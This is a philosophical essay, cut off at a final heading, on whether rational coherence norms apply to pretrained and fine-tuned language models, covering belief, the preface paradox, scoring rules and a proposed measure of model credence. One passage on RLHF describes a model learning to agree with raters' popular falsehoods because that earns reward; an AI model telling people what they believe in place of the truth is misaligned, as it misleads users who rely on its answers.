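# Whether rational norms such as coherence apply to language models, pretrained and fine-tuned

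## What coherence norms are and how language models are trained

Rational norms are standards for judging beliefs, inferences and decisions. Coherence norms are the rational norms that concern how a person's beliefs fit together. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not violates a coherence norm, whatever the evidence on either side. Philosophers and computer scientists now ask whether such norms apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. Nearly every model that the public uses is then trained further. Part of the debate is about this further training, which on one view can make norms apply to a model that did not apply to it before.

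For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the film *Taal* came out later than the film *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered yes 25 times out of 25. When they swapped the titles, it answered yes 23 times out of 25. The two answers cannot both be true. The model dated *Taal* to 1999 throughout, but placed the other film before or after it depending on the question.

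A person who answered like this would look irrational, but it is less clear that the model is. When the experimenters asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, with extended reasoning switched off, the model replied that it had no specific information. With reasoning switched on, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. Perhaps it had no belief about the date, and therefore no contradictory beliefs about it.

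Some contradictions look even less like a clash of opinions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short arguments and asked about each conclusion in both affirmative and negated forms. DeepSeek-R1 32B, an open model run with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, answered yes to 95% of the affirmative questions about valid arguments and to 98% of the questions asking whether a conclusion was incorrect or invalid. A device that always printed "yes" would give much the same answers, and nobody would say it had inconsistent beliefs.

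### Rational, irrational and arational

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of not being rational. Its example of the first is a toaster, which is *arational* because the standards of rationality do not apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because the standards apply and the person fails to meet them. A subject is *rational* if the standards apply to it and it meets them.

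Some mental states are arational, meaning that they are neither rational nor irrational. *Irrationality* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2025) gives the example of idly imagining that one is the world Rubik's Cube champion. Inference, by contrast, seems to be always either rational or irrational. Someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, either concludes that q or makes a mistake. So rational norms can govern some of a mind's states and not others, and a language model might have many states that represent the world, as a daydream does, but none that rational norms govern.

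The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang hold that language models, if they think, are rational, meaning that they make correct inferences in most cases. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) replies that an irrational subject also thinks, because being irrational means making incorrect inferences, and making inferences is thinking. If that is right, a critic who regards language models as mindless text predictors should call them arational rather than irrational, and should not cite their contradictions as evidence of bad thinking.

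The dispute over coherence norms is about rationality in the *representational* sense. This sense concerns whether the states inside a system represent the world, and whether its behavior comes from them in the proper way, as a person's action comes from beliefs and desires. In what Hofweber and colleagues call the *deflationary* sense, a system is rational if it does what it should, by whatever means. A route planner that always finds the shortest road is rational in this sense. A model that gives excellent answers may still not be rational in the representational sense, because its success might come from a mechanism that represents nothing.

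### Coherence, accuracy and evidence

Many philosophers call coherence *structural* rationality and contrast it with *substantive* rationality, which means responding properly to reasons, including evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief Ravi should drop, and a political agnostic may have no view, but all three can agree that the two beliefs are inconsistent without knowing what evidence Ravi has. This makes coherence convenient to test in a language model, because the tester needs only the model's answers and some logic.

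Coherence also differs from accuracy. If all of someone's beliefs are true, they are consistent, because truths cannot contradict one another. But false sentences can also be consistent with one another, as they can be in a novel. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists accuracy and coherence as separate requirements for anything inside a model to count as belief-like.

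Experimenters can score coherence and truth separately. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) does this with questions about a claim A, a rule that A implies B, and B itself. A model that accepts all three counts as coherent, and one that accepts A and the rule but rejects B does not. The test excludes sets where the model does not accept both A and the rule. A separate score measures whether the claims the model accepts are true.

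The simplest coherence norms concern *full belief*, where one either believes something or does not. They forbid believing both p and not-p, and usually other sets of beliefs that cannot all be true. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), models listened to a recording and answered whether the speaker was over 13 and whether the speaker was over 18. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), they answered that the speaker was not over 13 but was over 18. If those answers expressed beliefs, the beliefs violated a norm of logical coherence, even though neither is the negation of the other.

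Philosophers disagree about how far the logical norms reach. Some inconsistencies take a long proof to uncover, and it seems harsh to call people irrational for missing them. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake somewhere. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet many philosophers still find the author reasonable. It is therefore safest to call someone irrational only when the contradiction is small and obvious.

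Other coherence norms concern *credence*, the strength of a belief as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.9 that it will rain is a fairly strong belief about rain, and it differs from the belief that the chance of rain is 90%, which is a belief about a probability and can itself be strong or weak. *Probabilism* is the view that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability, so that for any claim,

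$$cr(p) + cr(\neg p) = 1$$

where $cr(p)$ is the credence in p and $\neg p$ is its negation. Credences of 0.6 in p and 0.41 in not-p break this rule by a hundredth. The encyclopedia uses numbers like these to show how coherence and evidence might come apart. Suppose the evidence is loose enough to permit either 0.6 or 0.61 for p. It then permits either 0.4 or 0.39 for not-p. Someone who holds 0.61 for p and 0.4 for not-p has two credences that the evidence allows one by one, and the pair is incoherent all the same.

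All of these norms are *synchronic*, meaning that they apply to the beliefs someone has at one time. *Diachronic* norms govern how beliefs change over time. The best known is conditionalization, which requires a person who learns evidence e to set their new credence in p equal to their old credence in p conditional on e, or $cr_{new}(p) = cr_{old}(p \mid e)$. Philosophers disagree about whether violating this norm is a form of incoherence, since the conflict is between an earlier state and a later one.

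### How developers train a language model

Training starts with *pretraining*. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. After "New Orleans is in", to use an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behavior, so that the token that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability the next time. Over a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the quantity to reduce, called the loss, is

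$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before the t-th. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula without the minus sign, as a score to maximize on average over the whole collection of text. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Truth does not appear in the formula. If the passage comes from a flat-earth pamphlet, the model lowers its loss by predicting what the pamphlet goes on to claim.

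A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does little else on request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences about Bush's time in office.

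The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report that frontier models now go through a "midtraining" stage between the two. Their own midtraining used hundreds of billions of tokens from software projects and build logs, with a small share from records of AI agents at work. Claims about models "trained only to predict text" fit the older two-stage picture better than they fit many current models.

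Fine-tuning follows pretraining and takes several forms. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with suitable answers and apply the pretraining formula to the tokens of each answer, given its prompt. This rewards the model for reproducing the collected answer token by token.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate or compare the answers as wholes, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) explains that *preference optimization* uses the same kind of human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization, trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

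With *verifiable rewards*, a program replaces the judge. It runs the code or compares the final number with the known solution, and training rewards attempts that pass. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose this method over RLHF because every prompt in their collection had an unambiguous check, so they could avoid the noise of a reward model. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning. It also notes that reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of attempt a model already makes, so it reshapes what the model learned in earlier stages.

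Developers usually train a released model with several of these methods. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) document every training stage of two open Swiss models. They continued pretraining on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and direct preference optimization. For the smaller model, they added a last stage that trains it to follow a published charter of principles. "Fine-tuned" can therefore mean trained to imitate demonstrations, to produce outputs a judge prefers, or to produce outputs that pass a check. Anyone who holds that fine-tuning changes which norms apply to a model has to specify which of these kinds of training makes the change.

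### Three questions

Hofweber and colleagues divide the subject into three questions: whether a language model has beliefs or other states to which rational norms could apply, whether coherence norms apply to those states, and whether the model meets those norms. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the model is arational, at least as far as coherence goes. If coherence norms do apply and the model fails to meet them, it is irrational.

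Their answer is that pretrained models are generally arational, because beliefs are judged by whether they are true and next-token prediction does not supply that standard, while models fine-tuned for truthfulness fall under both logical and probabilistic norms. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal, so the training goal alone does not settle what a model believes. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more sceptical, arguing that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behavior on the assumption that it is rational, however it came to behave that way. Others accept that talk of belief may be useful but deny that any rational norm applies to today's models. The third question is empirical,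 and experiments have found that both pretrained and fine-tuned models give contradictory answers, at rates that vary widely with the model and the wording of the question.

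## The case that only models trained for truth have beliefs that must be consistent

Hofweber and colleagues answer the first two questions with the idea that being false is a defect in a belief but not in an imagining. Whether a model has beliefs therefore depends on whether its internal states are defective when they are false.

### How belief differs from imagining

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* distinguishes belief from attitudes such as imagining and desire, whose contents can also be false. In its example, someone can imagine that snow is black without making a mistake, but believing it is a mistake. Philosophers express this difference by calling truth the *standard of correctness* for belief.

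Like imaginings, assumptions are not held to the standard of truth. Shah and Velleman (2005) observe in *Doxastic Deliberation* that people adopt an assumption because it helps with an inquiry or an argument, and keep it only as long as it helps, whether or not it is true. But if the president asserts that Iraq is harboring weapons of mass destruction, a listener can settle whether to believe it only by considering whether Iraq has the weapons. Whether to suppose or imagine that it has them is a separate question. Shah and Velleman explain that to think of an attitude as a belief is already to hold it to the standard of truth.

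Some philosophers think they can identify belief without a standard of truth. In *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination*, Sinhababu uses counterexamples to argue that applying a norm of truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing something rather than imagining it. On this view, differences in what the two states do are enough to tell them apart. If that is right, a pretrained model whose states functioned as beliefs do would have beliefs, whatever its training rewarded. Shah and Velleman reply to the version of this view that defines belief by its influence on action. They argue that people also act on assumptions as if they were true, so this influence cannot be what makes a state a belief. A critic of the truth standard could accept that point and rely on other functional differences instead.

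Pretraining text includes novels, so a state that helps a model continue a Sherlock Holmes story might be true of that story and therefore seem correct. In *Belief-Like Imagining and Correctness*, Chasid (2021) holds that what people imagine can be true or false in the imaginary world their imagining is directed at, but denies that this makes the imagining literally correct or incorrect. By the same reasoning, a model's state would not become a belief by fitting the story.

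### The argument in steps

The argument of Hofweber and colleagues has the following steps.

1. A language model has internal states that represent the world, and these states help to cause what it writes.
2. A state that represents the world is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
3. The standard of correctness for a model's states comes from the purpose of its training.
4. The purpose of pretraining is to predict text, so a pretrained model's states are defective only if they make its predictions worse.
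5. So a pretrained model has no beliefs.
6. Some training has truth as part of its purpose, and gives a model's states truth as their standard of correctness.
7. So a model with such training can have beliefs.
8. Beliefs that contradict one another cannot all be true, so at least one of them is defective.
9. So a norm of logical coherence applies to the beliefs of a truth-trained model, and no such norm applies to the states of a pretrained one.

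Hofweber and colleagues grant the first premise for the sake of argument. Many critics of language models reject it because they doubt that a system trained only on text can represent the world. Granting it makes the conclusion more striking, because the argument then implies that pretrained models lack beliefs even if they represent the world very well.

For example, suppose a pretrained model has learned where European cities are. This helps it predict text, because most writers know roughly where the cities are. If most of the text had placed Vienna in Portugal, a state that placed Vienna in Austria would raise the loss, and training would adjust the parameters to remove it. The true state would be defective by the standard of pretraining's purpose. On this argument, an accurate world model is therefore no evidence of belief. Similarly, a novelist may imagine a London that matches the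 real city street for street, but the match does not make the imagining a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues state their conclusions more cautiously than the numbered steps do. They write that pretrained models "do not generally have beliefs", and that models with the right further training "might well have beliefs". The second hedge reflects a gap between steps 6 and 7, because premise 2 gives a necessary condition for belief that may not be sufficient. A thermometer's reading is defective if it is wrong, but people don't think thermometers have beliefs. The case for belief in truth-trained models rests on their having both the right standard and states that represent the world and cause what they write, and even then belief is only a possibility.

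### Whether training can set a standard

The argument depends heavily on its third premise, which Shah and Velleman's work gives a reason to doubt. They distinguish how a state is *regulated*, meaning how it forms, changes and disappears, from the standard it ought to meet. One of them had earlier held that a state regulated by a truth-tracking mechanism is correct only if it is true. The other objected that how a state is regulated need not determine the standard it ought to meet, and they now agree on this. Rewarding a language model for true answers might therefore make its states follow the truth quite closely without making truth the standard they ought to meet.

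The best reply is that premise 3 concerns purpose, and a purpose sets a standard that a mechanism alone does not. A kitchen scale that reads ten grams too high is wrong because its makers built it to show weight. Hofweber and colleagues argue this way when they insist that the standard depends on what the states should do, not on what they happen to do. They also admit that it is unclear exactly what a state needs in order to have truth as its standard. Filling that gap would require a theory of function, and such theories differ on cases like this one.

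Another, weaker worry is that a language model has no goals and so cannot aim at anything. Philosophers who say that belief aims at truth have taken the aim to be a goal of the believer, a function of the believer's cognitive system, or a norm that governs belief. Only the first reading requires a believer with intentions, and Shah and Velleman reject it as a general account because perception produces many human beliefs without any goal-directed activity. The premise requires only the second or third reading.

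Shah and Velleman also allow that beliefs can respond to things other than evidence. Wishful thinking influences what people believe, and the results are still beliefs, so belief cannot require perfect sensitivity to the truth. By the same reasoning, a model trained for truth may still have habits from pretraining that are unrelated to truth, but those habits alone would not prevent its states from being beliefs.

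### Fine-tuning, perception and selected text

Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways a model can acquire truth as a standard. The first is fine-tuning for truthfulness, where developers reward true answers or train the model on examples of them. The model can then acquire the function of producing true text. If its internal states cause that text in the proper way, being true becomes part of the function of those states.

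They raise a doubt about this route. In RLHF, people can reward only what they *believe* to be true. Suppose every rater believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model then gets more reward for agreeing than for telling the truth, so the reward favors a state that represents the raters' opinion. Yet the paper's conclusion counts models fine-tuned with RLHF among those fine-tuned for truthfulness, without mentioning this doubt. The argument requires that RLHF reward truth in practice, which is an empirical question.

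The second way is perception. If developers connect a model to a camera, the images can change its internal states much as sight changes a person's beliefs. Perception's function is to show how things are, so states that respond to it properly can take on truth as their standard. A model that learned from text and comic books would process images without perceiving anything, because those images have no proper connection to the world.

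Hofweber and colleagues separate two meanings of the common claim that a camera "grounds" a language model. In one sense, grounding gives a state its content, so that it represents Vienna, for example. The first premise already assumes that a model's states have content. In the other sense, grounding makes a state that already has content responsive to how things are. Perception adds this second kind of grounding, but they also raise the doubt that a camera may connect a model only to how things appear. A stick half under water looks bent on camera, as it does to the eye.

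They respond that people face the same problem. Philosophers have long disputed whether human perception gives access to the world or only to appearances, and few conclude that people have no beliefs. The comparison with perception fits cameras better than it fits raters. When a person's eyes mislead them, perception has failed, but when a model learns to repeat a popular falsehood because raters reward it, the reward has worked as it was set up to, even if the developers would have preferred the truth. To treat the two cases alike, one has to say that the developers' purpose sets the standard and that the reward serves it imperfectly.

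The third way relies more explicitly on the developers' purpose. A developer could pretrain a model on text chosen because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues think one could argue that the model's states would then have the function of being true. They don't think it is enough for the text to happen to be true, because the standard of correctness depends on what the states should do, and text that is true by chance doesn't change what they should do.

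This argument has the odd consequence that two identical models could differ in whether they have beliefs. Two developers might train identical models on the same encyclopedia, one choosing it because experts had checked every article and the other because it was free. The finished models would have the same parameters and give the same answers. Yet the first might have beliefs and the second would have none, so a contradiction could be irrational only in the first. Someone who thinks that belief depends only on what is inside a system, or on how it behaves, will take this as a refutation of the argument.

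Hofweber and colleagues can reply that standards often depend on history. A blunt axe head from a smith's workshop is a bad axe head, but a blunt stone that happens to have the same shape is not. However, if the developers' purpose sets the standard, it is harder to explain why truth is not a standard for ordinary pretraining, since many developers pretrain a model as the first stage in building an assistant that gives true answers. The argument needs a sense of "purpose" narrow enough to exclude that further aim and broad enough to include the choice of a reliable encyclopedia.

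### From truth to logical coherence

If truth-trained models have beliefs, we still need a reason why those beliefs should be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues start with an argument that no language model needs to be consistent. A machine learning model is supposed to learn its training data. Text from the internet constantly contradicts itself, so a model that captured it properly would take on its contradictions, and requiring consistency would go against the model's task. Hofweber and colleagues say people differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

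They accept this argument for pretrained models but reject it for models trained for truth, because there the norm of consistency follows from the norm of truth. A false belief fails the standard for belief, and an inconsistent set contains at least one false belief. We can therefore know that an inconsistent set fails the standard somewhere without checking any of its beliefs against the facts.

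One objection is that people also learn much of what they know from sources that contradict each other. If a pretrained model need not be consistent because its data conflict, it seems that the same should hold for a person who has read two conflicting biographies of Napoleon. Hofweber and colleagues reply that even when a person's evidence conflicts, the facts it concerns are consistent. The reader is trying to find out what Napoleon did, and Napoleon did not both win and lose at Waterloo.

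This is a good reply, but it shows that the argument depends on the standard of correctness rather than on contradictions in the training text. The two biographies describe a consistent world whether a person or a language model reads them, but the person's beliefs ought to match Napoleon's life, while the pretrained model's states need only predict the biographies. Suppose a developer pretrained a model on one long fantasy saga without contradictions. The model's states would probably be more consistent, but by premise 4 they would still not be beliefs, and no coherence norm would apply to them.

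A model also probably does not need contradictory states to predict contradictory text. A historian of religion can predict what a Catholic and a Lutheran pamphlet will each claim about the Mass, without agreeing with both, by keeping track of who holds which view. A pretrained model could do the same, and then consistency would not conflict with its task. Hofweber and colleagues can concede that a pretrained model may be consistent, because they conclude only that nothing requires it to be. If contradictory states predicted the text equally well, the purpose of pretraining would give no reason to prefer consistent ones.

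Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model pretrained on inconsistent text and then fine-tuned for truth is still required to match that text, as well as to be coherent. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing at coherence or correctly reproducing what it learned from its data.

### Reasonable beliefs that cannot all be true

The preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a book but expects a mistake somewhere in it, is a more serious problem for the step from truth to consistency. The philosopher David Makinson set out the paradox in 1965 by quoting a real preface, in which the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologized for the errors in a 1952 textbook. The textbook's 1982 reprint contains three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

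Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, describes a version of the preface paradox that doesn't involve an author. Friends visit a house during the year, and each writes an interesting fact in the visitors' book. The last one writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. It seems reasonable to believe every entry, including the last. Rejecting the last entry would be dogmatic, rejecting only some of the earlier ones would be arbitrary, and believing nothing in the book would be far too sceptical. Littlejohn concludes that a rational person can hold beliefs they know to be inconsistent. A model trained for truth is in a similar position, because it has learned from a vast number of mostly reliable sources and has good reason to expect some errors among them.

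We can test how much consistency the aim of truth requires by scoring beliefs. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, a false belief loses 1.5, and having no belief scores 0. Daoust (2020) compares the four possible attitudes to a claim p in this way, and these numbers give the following comparison.

| Beliefs held | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| p only | 1 | −1.5 |
| not-p only | −1.5 | 1 |
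| neither | 0 | 0 |
| both | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If a false belief is worse than a true one is good, then believing both p and not-p is worse than believing neither, whatever the facts are. The assumption is plausible, because otherwise someone about to toss a fair coin would do no worse by believing both that it will land heads and that it will land tails than by believing neither. Hofweber and colleagues are therefore right that anyone who cares only about truth has a reason to avoid a flat contradiction.

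*Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) applies the same kind of scoring to larger sets of beliefs, with different results. In a lottery with three tickets and one winner, someone might believe of each ticket that it will lose. These three beliefs are inconsistent with the fact that one ticket wins. But exactly two of them will be true, so they earn 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points whichever ticket wins, while dropping all three would earn nothing. Easwaran proves that in such cases no other set of beliefs would always score at least as high and sometimes higher. Someone who cares only about believing truths and avoiding falsehoods may therefore have no reason to give up an inconsistent set.

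The scoring also shows how far consistency does follow. Let R be the points for a true belief and W the cost of a false one. If n beliefs cannot all be true, at least one is false, so together they score at most

$$(n-1)R - W$$

When this number is negative, dropping all n beliefs is certain to be better. The truth norm therefore rules out every inconsistent set with fewer than 1 + W/R members. If the penalty for a false belief is 99 times the reward for a true one, the norm rules out any inconsistent set of fewer than 100 beliefs. A long book can contain more claims than that, and its author can reasonably keep believing them all.

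So the preface paradox limits Hofweber and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it. An inconsistent set of beliefs must contain a falsehood, but it does not follow that one should avoid every such set, because doing so may mean giving up many truths. The argument instead supports a norm against small inconsistencies. Many philosophers accept roughly this norm. Henry Kyburg, who used the lottery to argue for tolerating joint inconsistency, still rejected belief in any outright contradiction, and Littlejohn reports that most philosophers require any two beliefs to be consistent. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposes criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them.

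The weaker norm rules out the plainest contradictions in language models. Claude's answers about *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran* are inconsistent with each other, and the preface paradox does not justify holding inconsistent beliefs when there are only two. Tests with three claims are less clear. If a model accepts A, accepts that A implies B, and believes that B is false, the aim of truth is certain to rule out the combination only if a false belief counts against the model more than twice as much as a true one counts for it.

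Some philosophers would keep the requirement of full consistency by changing what counts as belief. On one view Littlejohn discusses, a belief is one's best guess in answer to a particular question. Suppose Venus Williams has a 40% chance of winning a tournament and nobody else has more than 10%. A sensible person would guess Venus if asked who will win, but would guess no if asked whether Venus will win. On this view, the two guesses are consistent because each answers a different question, with its own list of possible answers.

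This matters for language models because experimenters usually look for contradictions by asking more than one question. On the best-guess view, a model that changes its answer with the question may have done nothing wrong. This defence would not apply to the two answers about the films, since both questions ask which film came out later and so have the same possible answers. Littlejohn also rejects the best-guess view as a full account of belief. Someone who merely guesses that Venus won becomes pleased about it only when the matter is settled. There seems to be a stronger state than guessing, and that state is the one that can be both reasonable and inconsistent.

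### Whether coherence is a requirement of its own

Hofweber and colleagues derive the coherence norm from the standard of truth, but some philosophers think no such norm exists. Niko Kolodny argues that when people decide what to believe, all that matters is what is likely to be true given their evidence. A flat-earther who removes every contradiction from the theory is still wrong about the shape of the Earth, so coherence as such does not help. A truth-trained model that contradicts itself has at least one false belief, and if Kolodny is right, calling it incoherent adds no further criticism.

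Daoust answers that Kolodny and the scoring argument can both be right. Kolodny shows that there is not always a reason *to be consistent*, since there is no reason to hold some consistent sets of beliefs. The scoring argument shows that there is a reason *not to be inconsistent*, since some alternative is bound to do better. These claims are compatible because a reason against one option need not be a reason for each of the others. Hofweber and colleagues need only the claim about inconsistency. A model could avoid inconsistency about when a film came out by having no belief about it.

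Benjamin Kiesewetter accepts that incoherence is a real failing but explains it through reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a combination of attitudes is incoherent when at least one of them must lack sufficient reason, whatever the person's situation. Evidence never sufficiently supports both p and not-p, so anyone who believes both has at least one belief that the evidence does not sufficiently support. Critics object that there can be adequate reasons for each attitude even when the combination is incoherent. Suppose someone is permitted but not required to go to the supermarket, and can get there only by bicycle. They intend to go and believe that they must get on the bicycle to do so, but do not intend to get on it. Each attitude seems permissible, but the combination is incoherent. Kiesewetter replies that an intention one will not carry out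 is likely to waste time and effort, which is a reason against the combination.

In *Rationality is not coherence*, Heinzelmann (2024) argues that two proposed coherence norms can make demands that nobody could meet together. One requires people to intend what they judge they ought to do and can do. The other requires them, other things being equal, to keep their intentions over time. Heinzelmann argues that rationality is instead a matter of responding to the reasons one has. But both norms concern intentions, and the second concerns change over time. The norm against believing both p and not-p creates no such conflict by itself, because dropping either belief is always enough to comply.

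On Kiesewetter's account, rationality consists entirely in responding to reasons. A model can respond to evidence only if it has some, and Hofweber and colleagues find it hard to say what evidence would be for present models. If such a model has no evidence, a contradiction in it might not be irrational, because there is no evidence it has failed to respect. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this result only because they base the coherence norm on the standard of truth, which a state can fail to meet whether or not the system has evidence.

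Alex Worsnip offers a different basis for requiring consistency, treating coherence and responsiveness to reasons as two genuine kinds of rationality, neither reducible to the other. On this account, attitudes are incoherent when it is difficult to keep them all while fully aware of having them. Believing something partly consists in having some disposition to revise when a contradiction with one's other beliefs becomes plain. If a language model had no tendency to change either of two contradictory answers when both were in view, it might not count as believing both, in which case the contradiction would not be irrational. The norm would therefore depend on how the model responds to its own contradictions, and the purpose of its training would matter only through its effect on those responses.

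On the account closest to Hofweber and colleagues' own, attitudes are incoherent when they cannot all achieve their aim. Beliefs aim at truth, so inconsistent beliefs are incoherent. The preface paradox is an obvious difficulty for this account, and the natural response is to fall back on the norm against small inconsistencies. The account also has trouble with credences. A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so the fact that contradictory beliefs cannot all be true gives no reason to make credences coherent. Hofweber and colleagues rely on a separate argument about accuracy for credences.

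## Strength of belief and the argument for probabilistic coherence

People hold some beliefs more strongly than others. Probabilism is the norm that these strengths, called credences, should obey the laws of probability. It can apply to a language model only if something counts as the model's credence in a claim. Language models compute probabilities at every step, but these don't automatically count as credences, because they are probabilities of words, and a credence concerns what a sentence means.

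### Coherence over strings and coherence over claims

To choose its next word, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question of who directed *Fight Club* as an example. Suppose a model gives "David" a probability of 0.9, and gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.95 after "David". Then the string "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

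A model that writes one token at a time in this way is called autoregressive. The formula guarantees that its probabilities for strings obey the axioms of probability whatever it has learned, so an untrained network with random parameters is as coherent over strings as a finished chatbot.

Coherence over strings does not make the model coherent over what the strings say. "Vienna is in Austria or Hungary" is true whenever "Vienna is in Austria" is true, so a coherent believer gives it at least as much credence. But any text that begins with the longer string also begins with the shorter one, so the longer string can never be more probable. The probability of a sentence reflects how likely people are to write it, and people seldom write long or obvious truths.

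Asking the model questions avoids this problem but creates another. The probabilities of "yes" after "Is Vienna in Austria?" and after "Is it false that Vienna is in Austria?" belong to different distributions. Each distribution adds up to 1, and the formula doesn't connect them. A model could give "yes" a probability of 0.95 after both questions and still be coherent over strings.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

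Hofweber and colleagues accept that token probabilities are not credences, but think credences can be computed from them. Their proposal is the *Minimal Assent Connection* (MAC). Its starting point is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether p:

$$cr(p) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Is it the case that } p?)$$

This number is too low, because a model can also agree by writing "sure" or "indeed". An experimenter could force the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but that would change the model or the text it is continuing, so the method would no longer apply to every model as it stands. Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including "I couldn't agree more", to get the assent probability *as(p)*. The sum has to count each reply only once, since the probability of "yes" already includes longer replies that start with it, such as "yes,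 indeed".

Assent alone still understates the credence. A chatbot may reply that it cannot discuss the topic, and the probability of such replies has nothing to do with how strongly it believes p. So Hofweber and colleagues also add up the ways of dissenting, such as "no" and "never", to get *ds(p)*, and they define credence as a ratio:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model assents to p with probability 0.45, dissents from p with probability 0.15 and gives some other reply with probability 0.40. Its credence in p is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. For practical work, Hofweber and colleagues suggest an approximation that counts only the words "yes" and "no". Its accuracy may vary from model to model.

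The hardest cases are hedged replies such as "I am quite sure that p" or "I doubt it". Hofweber and colleagues leave these out of both sums because a hedge should match the speaker's credence. For example, someone should say they are certain only if their credence is very high. This is plausibly a separate coherence norm. If hedges helped determine the credence, it would be harder to find a model whose hedges failed to match it.

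Keeling and Street consider the same ratio, which they call the normalised bridge principle, and reject it partly because of hedges. They agree that a reply such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke" is no evidence of whether the model believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. But "probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do, so a method that counts replies because of what they mean has no good reason to ignore them. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, however, including both involves two scales of confidence, the probability of the word and the strength of the word, and there is no obvious way to combine them.

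I think this objection succeeds against MAC as a general definition. Suppose a model answers "probably not" with probability 0.90, "yes" with 0.02 and "no" with 0.01. MAC gives it a credence of 0.67 in the claim, even though its answer is nearly always "probably not". The ratio is more believable when most replies are a plain "yes" or "no", and an experimenter could decline to assign a credence when they aren't.

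### Why the definition leaves coherence open

MAC always gives a number from 0 to 1, but it does not guarantee that the credences in p and not-p add up to 1. The experimenter finds the credence in not-p by asking a second question. Suppose the model assents to not-p with probability 0.21 and dissents with probability 0.39. Its credence in not-p is then 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.39) = 0.35. Adding this to its credence of 0.75 in p gives 1.10.

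Hofweber and colleagues consider it a strength that the definition allows incoherent credences. A rational believer would assent to not-p as readily as it dissents from p, but they treat this as a norm for credences, not as part of the definition. A definition that set the credence in not-p to one minus the credence in p would make this kind of incoherence impossible, so there would be no reason to test for it.

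The definition does create a problem with another axiom, which gives every logical truth a probability of exactly 1. The formula for token probabilities gives every token, including "no", a probability above zero. So a model's credence in "either it is raining or it is not" will be at least slightly below 1, unless the computer rounds the difference away. If MAC is right, then strictly no model meets the norm. This matters little if violations come in degrees, since it is then most useful to ask how far a model is from coherence.

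### The accuracy argument

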